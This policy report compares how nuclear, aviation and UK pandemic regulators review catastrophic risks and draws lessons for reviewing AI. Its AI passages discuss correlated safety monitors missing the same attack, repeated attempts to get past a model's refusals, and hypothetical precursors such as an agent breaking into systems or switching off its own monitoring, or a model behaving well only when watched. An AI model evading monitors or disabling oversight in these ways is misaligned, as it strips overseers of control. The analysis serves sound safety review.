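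In June 2013 the NRC replaced its original order with one that required vents able to work in a severe accident (Kearney 2017, *Hardened Vents and Filtration*). The commissioners dropped the rulemaking on filtering in 2015, so the NRC never required filters.

The participants in this dispute disagreed about how much weight to give a benefit that staff could describe but not price, though none of them rejected cost–benefit analysis. The same disagreement would arise far more often in a review of AI risks, because reviewers could price fewer of the benefits.

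### Predictions and the historical record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Five large ones have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 or so if Fukushima counts as a single accident because its three meltdowns shared a cause. Both rates are higher than the NRC's benchmark and the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one per 17,000.

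The study was about American plants, however, and Chernobyl's design was very different. The United States has had one meltdown at a large power reactor in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. (Fermi 1 was a small prototype, and including it would make two.) The table gives the chance of seeing at least one meltdown in that time, for several possible true rates:

| True rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years |
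|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 17,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% |

The old one-in-a-million assumption looks very doubtful, at least for the plants of that period. But the record isn't enough to tell whether the true rate was 1 in 10,000, which would justify buying the filter in the example above, or 1 in 50,000, which would not.

The past accident rate is also a poor guide to the danger from reactors today. Owners changed their equipment and training after each accident, so an average over several decades may overstate the present danger. If a company claims that its new design will melt down once in a million reactor-years, a fleet of 100 such reactors would have to run for 10,000 years before anyone could expect to see one meltdown.

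Regulators get some early evidence from precursors, minor events that share causes with a possible disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for six months. Analysts set the pump's chance of working to zero and recalculate the meltdown rate. In the event tree above, with independent pumps, the rate during those months would have been 1 in 10,000 a year instead of 1 in a million. This is a good way to find out which faults matter, but it still relies on the rest of the tree being right.

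### The overhaul since May 2025

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide each new reactor application within 18 months. Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order also pressed the agency to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050.

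The NRC missed its 23 November 2026 deadline for the new rules. By May it had issued five final rules out of a planned 27, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, blamed part of the delay on having to send rules to OIRA. In September he expected the work to continue "well into next year", according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026).

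The NRC completed several important changes. In March it approved Part 53, an optional route to a licence. Probabilistic risk assessment is central to this route, whereas under the older rules it mostly supplements fixed requirements (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). In October the NRC allowed companies to reuse safety data from Energy and Defense Department projects, and in November it set deadlines for contested licensing hearings. The largest change, a 553-page proposal on how companies site, build and run reactors, was still unfinished. Nieh had hoped to put a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

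The change most relevant to catastrophe review is a rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, published on 17 November. It will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop reviewing licence renewals automatically. It would also lose its power to recommend a rulemaking to the NRC and receive a reply within 90 days. That power resembles what Livermore wanted from a Catastrophic Risk Review, because it lets outside experts raise a neglected danger with an agency and require a response.

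Bowen and colleagues also favour fewer reviews of familiar designs, but they would let the committee choose which reviews to skip. They think the committee's work will become more important, because many proposed reactors use sodium, helium or molten salt as coolants, and the NRC has little recent experience with these.

The NRC expects the rule to save about $390,000 a year at a 7% discount rate. Suppose a major accident would cost $100 billion. The savings would then disappear if weaker review raised the country's yearly chance of such an accident by 1 in 256,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so we can't tell from these figures whether the rule is a good idea.

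Unquantified benefits were not enough to justify adding the filters, and the NRC has also tried to remove an existing precaution partly because it had never quantified the benefits. A separate order from April 2025 directed the agency to put expiry dates on some regulations. That December, it proposed to end a rule requiring designers to show that a new reactor could survive the impact of a large airliner. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025), the agency said it had not quantified the benefits when it made the rule and now thought the extra safety did not justify the cost. After objections in public comments, the NRC withdrew this part of the plan in January 2026 and left the decision for later, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026).

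Critics also worry about who now controls the regulator. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence" of the NRC, partly by requiring White House review of its rules. Nieh rejects this and says the agency still makes its own decisions. The NRC is also losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace some of its most senior staff, FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported.

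### What could work for AI

Nuclear analysts have advantages that AI reviewers lack. They know how much heat a reactor produces after it shuts down and how much pressure its containment can take. Pumps and valves have long service records. A plant may run for decades with much the same design, so a careful analysis stays useful. An AI developer may replace a frontier model within months, and nobody can calculate from physical laws what the new one will do.

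People also attack AI safeguards on purpose, whereas a pump that fails 1 time in 1,000 has no opponent looking for the conditions that make it fail. Suppose a model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests. Someone who makes 5,000 varied attempts, each with that same chance, has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) doubt that event and fault trees alone can provide much insight into catastrophic AI risks, which involve political and economic forces as well as faulty components. But they think variations on these methods could still be very useful. A tree might work for a narrow question, such as how a thief could steal a model's weights, even if it can't produce a believable probability of losing control of AI.

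The lesson about shared causes applies directly to AI monitors, because monitors built from the same base model may all miss the same attack. A developer might use three monitors to watch an agent and claim that, because each misses 1 attack in 100, all three will miss only one in a million. Reviewers should ask for evidence that the monitors fail independently before they accept that figure.

The institutions depend much less on physics. Congress could give a committee of outside experts the right to see a developer's safety case before release, publish its advice and receive a written answer. It could also copy the NRC's two levels, with a minimum standard that applies whatever the cost and a cost–benefit test for requirements beyond it. Someone would still have to set the minimum, and AI has no equivalent of core damage on which to base a benchmark.

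The backfit rule is harder to copy for AI. The NRC could order new vents at reactors that had been running for decades because it knew where they all were. A regulator could make a company change a model that runs on the company's own servers. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall every copy to add a safeguard, so precautions for those models have to come before release.

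## How does aviation find dangers before they cause a crash?

Aviation regulators can learn from millions of flights a year, while nuclear regulators have only a handful of meltdowns to study. Most problems on those flights hurt nobody. Aviation uses two kinds of review. Before airlines can fly a new design, its maker has to list the ways it could fail and show that the worst failures are extraordinarily unlikely. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines and officials search flight records and staff reports for warning signs of an accident. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for both kinds of review, and both have failed badly within the past decade.

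### One failure in a billion hours

An aircraft maker goes through each system and works out what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. It then gives each failure a severity rating, which determines how often the failure may happen. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has five ratings:

| Rating | Typical effect | Most often it may happen |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
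| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the pilots | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the pilots | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries or deaths, pilots may not cope | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The strictest limit goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They reasoned in three steps:

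- Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
- Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so a new design's systems should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
- An aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each could have a hundredth of that allowance, or one per billion hours.

The regulators assumed the figure of 100 because adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical. The FAA adopted their approach in 1982.

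Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years, or 90 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening in that time. If the design had 100 such possible failures, the fleet would suffer about nine crashes on average. The FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that experience has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable.

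Test flights cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. To show it with 95% confidence, a fleet would need to fly about 3 billion hours without the failure, more than 30 times the lifetime hours of the fleet above. Engineers therefore multiply the probabilities of smaller failures, as nuclear analysts do with event trees, and they face the same problem that one cause can produce several of those failures. They have to look for events that could disable several systems, such as a fire, bird strike or burst tyre, and for design or maintenance errors that would affect every backup.

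The FAA doesn't rely on calculated probabilities alone. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't allow designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A calculated rate of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

This limit is fixed, and a maker can't excuse a catastrophic failure by pointing to the fuel its aircraft will save. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an AI model's benefits could outweigh its catastrophic risk. But a fixed limit works only if the severity rating is correct. If a maker rates a catastrophic failure as merely hazardous, the rules allow it to happen 100 times as often and may allow a single broken part to cause it.

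### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated MCAS and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

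If Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have forbidden this design. Boeing chose a lower rating because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it. After the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software and a trained pilot together made up the system, but Boeing had never told pilots that MCAS existed.

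Boeing also had evidence that its assumption was wrong. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test from late 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response time of four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of having told the FAA.

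Boeing then redesigned MCAS during flight testing but left the old limits on the system's power in the hazard assessment and did not redo its study of combined failures. It also judged that repeated false activations would be no worse than one.

The FAA might have caught these mistakes if its own engineers had done more of the checking, but it lets approved Boeing employees certify parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing's share of the certification plans rose from a third to nearly 90% in three years, according to charts from the Transportation Department's inspector general (Negroni, *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*). Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it (Insurance Journal, 2020). FAA flight-test staff later knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training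 said they did not (American Machinist, *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*).

HSToday reported that the inspector general nevertheless found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA also found no violations in its own review in early 2019. The House staff concluded that the process itself was defective, since an aircraft that complied with it had crashed twice. That seems right, although a company that withholds a bad test result could undermine a better process too.

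The FAA had another chance after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated the risk of letting the MAX keep flying, assuming that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. American Machinist reports the result as 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. The two crashes killed an average of 173 people each, so this rate implies about one crash per 65 million hours. That is about 15 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, and a fleet that flew a billion hours over its life would have about 15 such crashes.

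The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which one of its officials expected in about six weeks. The second crash came 15 weeks after he gave that estimate. If 350 aircraft flew nine hours a day during those 15 weeks, the chance of another crash was about 0.5% at the FAA's estimated rate, so waiting may have looked reasonable at the time. But the chance would have been 5% if 1 pilot in 10 failed to respond correctly, and 23% if half did. A later inspector general's review found that the FAA lacked quantified data on human behaviour and that its guidance for such estimates was a decade old, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

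Congress has since told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly. The 2024 guidance still lets a manufacturer count on pilots to correct a failure if doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength. AI developers make a similar assumption when they rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. Reviewers could ask developers to test how often that person notices a bad request, and could require new tests whenever the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

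### What airlines learn from ordinary flights

US airlines must have a safety management system, a set of routines for finding and controlling their own hazards. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists its four parts: a safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Risk management means analysing a hazard and choosing precautions. Assurance means checking that the precautions work, and promotion includes training staff and sharing what they learn. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, tracks events such as abandoned high-speed take-offs per 10,000 flights. It starts a risk review when it changes a procedure or finds that a precaution isn't working.

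Airlines also contribute to a shared programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from flight recordings and staff reports and combines them, so that one airline can learn from problems at another. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024. Pilots and controllers can report close calls and their own mistakes to the programme confidentially and without punishment. The recordings capture some events that nobody reports, and the reports can explain why an event happened.

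The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of government and industry, uses this kind of data to choose precautions that airlines adopt voluntarily. It was formed in 1997, after several years with many crash deaths. That February, a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*).

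The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures progress by "fatality risk", which depends on the share of people on board who die. A crash that kills everyone counts as one full planeload, and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25, whatever the size of the aircraft. In CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), 65 accidents add up to 13.9 full planeloads.

By 2007 CAST reported that its precautions had cut the US fatality rate by 83%, according to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008, but also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities".

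It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to CAST. A few large crashes dominate the annual totals, so the measured change depends heavily on which years are compared. In the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, deaths averaged 262 a year in 1994–96 and 18 a year in 2006–08, a fall of 93%. But deaths averaged only 7 a year in 1997–99, so measured from those years they more than doubled.

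Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. The Flight Safety Foundation puts the global risk of a passenger dying on a flight at one in 350,000 in 1968–77, one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. Werfelman (2024) says the risk fell by about half every ten years, and the decline began decades before CAST existed. If US risk would have halved anyway, an 83% fall left it at about a third of the level expected from that trend. CAST may well deserve much of the credit for the further improvement, but other changes specific to US aviation in those years may also have contributed.

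### The close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was using Route 4, which followed the Potomac River and passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it drifted over the water.

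The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. Its final report, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), includes a count of earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. Analysts drew it from radar records of 944,179 airline operations between October 2021 and December 2024:

| Distance between the aircraft | Encounters | Average per month |
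|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 |
| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 |

The first row includes the encounters in the other two. Many of these encounters may have been routine. Controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, and radar doesn't show when pilots were doing so. But other records also suggested a danger of collision. Airline pilots filed about 18 confidential reports a year of close calls with helicopters there, and 260 of 523 helicopter flights went above the altitude limit at least once on the part of Route 4 where the collision happened.

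No organisation put this evidence together. PSA had no access to the radar data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in the sharing programme and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. Pentagon policy required this monitoring, but an Army official testified that the Pentagon had refused to pay for it. The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to nearly all the evidence. Its software flagged 874 encounters around the airport as possible risks between June 2022 and May 2025, but its reviewers classed none as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule.

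Cockpit equipment instructs pilots to avoid other aircraft, but not below 900 feet, where airliners crossed Route 4 near Reagan National. The rate of these instructions, a common safety indicator, made the airport look relatively safe, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7.

Controllers had understood the danger without this analysis. After a near miss in 2013, a working group at the airport's tower proposed moving or closing the section of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled getting little explanation of why their superiors didn't adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for movements on the ground. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the section of Route 4.

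The FAA had the data and staff who understood it, but nobody had to respond to them. The agency was supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had done so around Washington. Collecting data amounts to a review only if someone must decide what to do about it and someone else checks that they have. Suppose a rule had required a named official, after ten encounters in the closest category, either to change the route or to publish reasons for keeping it. At 2.2 such encounters a month, the tenth would have come within five months.

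The NTSB recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of these encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved. Notice alone can be enough, as when one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its flights were setting off warnings in airliners. The FAA is merging five safety management operations into one. This may help the right people see the data, but it won't by itself make them act.

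### What would count as a precursor for AI?

A close encounter is a precursor because it shares causes with a collision. To estimate the danger, analysts need to know how often precursors happen and how likely each is to end in disaster. Near Washington, about 26 encounters a year fell in the closest category. If 1 in 500 of these ended in a collision, a collision would happen every 19 years on average, and if 1 in 5,000 did, every 190 years. If each collision killed 67 people and each death were valued at $13 million, the expected loss would be $46 million a year at the higher rate and $4.6 million at the lower. Even the lower figure might have justified moving a helicopter route, so officials did not need an exact probability to act.

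For AI, a precursor could be any event in which at least one safeguard failed and something else prevented serious harm. Examples might include:

- a model that helps a user with a dangerous step towards a pathogen, before a DNA supplier refuses the order
- an agent that enters a computer system without permission, before the owner shuts it out
- an agent that switches off its own monitoring, before an engineer happens to notice

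The reported way around Fable 5's safeguards would also qualify.

Reviewers could use bow tie analysis, a method that Koessler and Schuett recommend to AI companies, to choose which events to count. The analyst draws a possible disaster in the middle of a diagram, with its causes and the safeguards against them on one side, and its consequences and the means of limiting them on the other. A company can then record each time one of these safeguards fails. Koessler and Schuett warn that such techniques are not enough for catastrophic AI risks, and say that companies should also test their models for dangerous capabilities.

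Developers can collect records much faster than airlines. If a model carried out 10 million tasks a day, it would reach 3 billion in 300 days. A type of failure that had never happened in that time would probably occur less than once in a billion tasks, a rate that aircraft makers can only establish by calculation. But the developer might have replaced the model by then, and the old record might be of little use in judging the new one. The result would also hold only for failures the developer could detect, and only while people used the model in much the same way.

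Airlines have a pooled record with agreed definitions and a neutral body that removes companies' names. AI seems to have no established equivalent. Rules on reporting serious AI incidents may supply part of one, but they could miss events that harmed no one, which make up most of what pilots report confidentially. AI companies may hesitate to share such events if rivals, journalists or lawyers could use the information. Airlines had similar reasons for secrecy, and their programme suggests that confidentiality can overcome many of them.

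Even a complete record would be more useful for some dangers than for others. Minor and major break-ins by AI agents happen in much the same way, so a thousand minor ones could show a lot about how a major one might unfold, whereas cases of bad medical advice would show almost nothing about loss of control, however many were recorded. The hardest case is a model that behaves well when it can tell that someone is watching. A low count might then mean only that the method of counting could not detect the danger, as with the cockpit instructions near Washington.

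Developers can estimate how many violations their monitors miss by planting some and seeing how many are caught. If the monitors catch 60 of 100 planted violations and also flag 30 real ones, there are probably around 50 real violations in total. The total would be higher if real violations were harder to spot than planted ones, as they might well be if a model was trying to hide them.

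## How have pandemic scenarios and dangerous experiments been reviewed?

Aviation officials can study close calls every month, but severe pandemics come only a few times a century. Governments therefore plan for them by describing what a bad one might look like. British officials have done this since 2005, and Covid-19 severely tested their method. American officials have also tried to prevent one possible cause of a pandemic by reviewing experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

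### The reasonable worst-case scenario

The British government keeps a classified list of possible emergencies, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, the 2023 edition lists 89 risks, from terrorist attacks to floods. For each one, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk excluding highly unlikely variations.

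The department responsible for a subject writes the scenario, so the health department writes disease scenarios. Before Covid-19, a Cabinet Office team called the Civil Contingencies Secretariat set the rules and could challenge departments' submissions. Under its 2019 guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published, an event generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year to be included. Officials could also leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one.

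The department then scores the scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes the 2023 version, in which officials estimate the chance that the scenario will happen within five years, or within two years for deliberate attacks. The top likelihood score, 5, means a chance of more than 25%. Each lower score covers chances about a fifth as large, so a 4 means roughly 5% to 25% and a 1 means less than 0.2%. Officials also score seven types of harm from 0 to 5, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine these into one impact score.

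These scores are easy to misread because the chance of any influenza pandemic is higher than the chance of the reasonable worst case. In 2018 civil servants told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, based on the three in the 20th century. They put deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. A 3% yearly chance of any influenza pandemic is about 14% over five years, which would score a 4. However, two of the three 20th-century pandemics were much milder than the third. If only one in five were as bad as the scenario, the five-year chance of the scenario would be about 3%, which would score a 3.

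Experts from universities, industry and charities check the scenarios and scores. The 2019 guidance lists ten review groups, on subjects such as economics, cyberattacks and human behaviour. These groups reviewed what departments had written, but nobody outside government reviewed the method as a whole until the Royal Academy of Engineering did so in 2021.

Officials plot the scores on a chart to decide what needs a plan. In 2019, risks in the chart's red area were likely to need their own plans. For many other risks, officials planned for consequences common to different emergencies, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. Planners also use the scenario to set the scale of the plan. If 32.8 million people might fall ill, as in the 2019 influenza scenario, they have to ask how hospitals, care homes and food suppliers would cope without much of their staff.

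### Why Britain prepared for influenza

The Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on preparedness in July 2024. As Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, explains, the government had only two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in humans:

| Edition | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
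| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 resembled neither the new-disease scenario nor the influenza scenario. More than 235,000 people in the UK had died with it by the end of 2023, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. That is over 1,000 times the 2019 figure for a new disease, but less than a third of the figure for influenza. Planners had therefore imagined a deadlier pandemic than Covid-19, but only one caused by influenza.

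The health department took the figure of 200 from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed nobody in Britain. In 2013 its expert committee had called an outbreak of a new disease "probable" but said nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact beyond that. The department nevertheless gave a small, precise number, which planners took to mean that a new disease would not spread far.

The rule against similar scenarios probably made the gap harder to notice. A severe coronavirus and a severe influenza would both fill hospitals and keep staff at home, so officials could reasonably use one to represent the other. But governments may be able to prevent them in different ways. Health officials had found in 2005 that contact tracing and quarantine worked against SARS, even without a rapid test or a vaccine. Planners lost sight of this difference because they grouped diseases by their consequences.

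Planners also made opposite assumptions about prevention in the two scenarios. They counted the deaths that influenza would cause if no countermeasures worked, but assumed that basic contact tracing would soon control a new disease. They had no scenario for a pandemic that could be slowed only by testing and tracing on a huge scale, so nobody had to work out how many laboratories and tracers that would take.

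Reviewers of AI risks could make the same mistake. A hospital that loses power needs the same generators whether a criminal used an AI model to attack the grid or an AI agent attacked it without being told to. But the precautions that might have prevented the two attacks have little in common.

Hallett found five flaws in how the government assessed risk:

- It relied too much on a single pandemic scenario and its likelihood.
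- It planned to cope with illness and death more than to prevent them.
- It paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, could cause others.
- It overlooked long-term problems, such as poor health, that make some people more vulnerable.
- It did not connect its assessments closely enough to what the country could actually do.

Lockdown illustrates the third flaw. Officials had never assessed the side effects of such measures in advance, and the UK economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown.

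Some assurances in the old assessments were also false, or at least unsubstantiated. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for this plan, it received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, that the aim was to build capabilities and adapt them, and that her team lacked the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios. Some government departments went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Hammond's point about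 staff is stronger, but one more scenario, for a large coronavirus outbreak, would have been a small addition to a list of dozens of risks.

However, a better scenario might not have been enough. By early 2020 all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case, yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report* calls February "a lost month". Mark Sedwill, then the UK's most senior civil servant, later said the government had been slow to act partly because it focused on how likely the worst case was.

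### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Britain had rehearsed for outbreaks many times. In February 2016, officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak that grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. They discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 outbreak. The exercise produced 12 actions, including writing a briefing paper on South Korea and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign the actions to people but never did, and neither the briefing paper nor the comparison was completed.

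Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and they listed 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, work on 14 of them was still incomplete.

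Hallett reports that ministers discussed Cygnus in a cabinet sub-committee in February 2017 and set up a board to do the work. The sub-committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Ministers later argued that these preparations had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to pandemic work. But the board had already missed its original deadline of early 2018, so Brexit was not the only cause of the delay.

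Carrying out all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus would have helped hospitals and care homes, but it would not have given Britain a mass testing system. Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic, too late for anyone to practise stopping the disease. Exercise Alice dealt with containment, but only on a small scale. Hallett found that nobody had used the two exercises together to ask how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

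Secrecy made it harder for others to ask questions about the exercises. Only 8 of 42 local emergency planning groups took part in Exercise Cygnus. The association that represents English and Welsh councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and it didn't learn about Exercise Alice until 2022. The association's chief executive said that knowing about that exercise's discussion of quarantine would have changed local plans.

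The Inquiry returned to the consequences on 19 November 2026. Vesti.bg's *Нов доклад разкрива провал в началото на COVID-19 пандемията* reports that the Inquiry found scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but Britain had no system for mass testing, tracing or isolation for several months. The system worked very well once the government built it. That supports the view that planners were wrong to treat a pandemic's spread as inevitable, though Britain might still have struggled to pay for such a system before anyone had seen the danger.

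### The Inquiry's recommendations

Hallett made ten recommendations in 2024. Among other things, she wanted officials to assess a range of scenarios for each risk, hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish a report within three months of any exercise and an action plan within six. She also wanted "red teams" of outsiders to challenge official plans.

UK Government (2025) broadly agreed but kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities. It promised to display other scenarios more prominently, set up eight standing expert groups with independent chairs, and test a method that assesses how prepared the country is instead of how likely each risk is. The UK Health Security Agency has since published its own *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which adapts the national method to selected health threats. The government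 had said this work would include scenarios in which countermeasures reduce the harm, an effect the old influenza scenario left out.

In Hallett's view, her most important recommendation was a permanent independent body, set up by law, to advise on emergencies, assess the country's readiness and recommend what it needed. She wanted a temporary version within a year. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, noted that in January 2025 the government accepted the need for independent advice but did not commit to the body. Hallett raised it again in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). The minister replied in the Cabinet Office's *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett* (2025), promising more independent scrutiny and an update that summer. The July update, the Cabinet Office's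 *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), marked two other recommendations as closed but not this one.

The government's main reservation was that ministers must remain responsible for policy and spending. That is a weak objection to a body that would only give advice and publish assessments. The expert groups are useful, but their job is to question the risk assessment. An independent body could also have asked in 2018 why most of the lessons from Cygnus had not been fully implemented, much as the American reactor safety committee can demand a public answer from nuclear regulators.

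### Exercise Pegasus

The government held its next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, over three days in September and October 2025. According to the minister's description (Parallel Parliament, 2025), participants responded to a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Most enteroviruses cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Each day covered a different phase: the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage once it had spread. The government planned to rehearse recovery in 2026.

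Pegasus corrected two faults of Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and requiring participants to try to contain it. Every government department took part. But the organisers again used a single disease, and according to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, they chose objectives likely to produce useful lessons rather than trying to test the whole system.

Early findings informed a new pandemic strategy, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March 2026. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists measures including new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, bigger stocks of testing chemicals, and a draft bill that ministers could introduce for a range of pathogens. These measures address several gaps that Covid-19 exposed.

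The full report on Pegasus is due in winter 2026, according to the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. That is more than a year after the last of the exercise's three days. Hallett had recommended publishing within three months, and the government had said a large exercise might need 12. Until the report comes out, nobody outside government can check how many of its lessons officials have acted on.

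### Crimson Contagion

The US health department ran a similar series of exercises, called Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Federal agencies, hospitals and officials from 12 states took part. According to a draft report that the New York Times published in March 2020, participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states did not know how to request equipment, and American factories could not make enough masks and other protective supplies.

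The White House told the newspaper that it had responded with an order to improve influenza vaccines, which President Trump signed in September 2019. That order dealt with a problem specific to influenza, but the shortage of masks and the confusion over who was in charge could arise in any pandemic, and both recurred in 2020.

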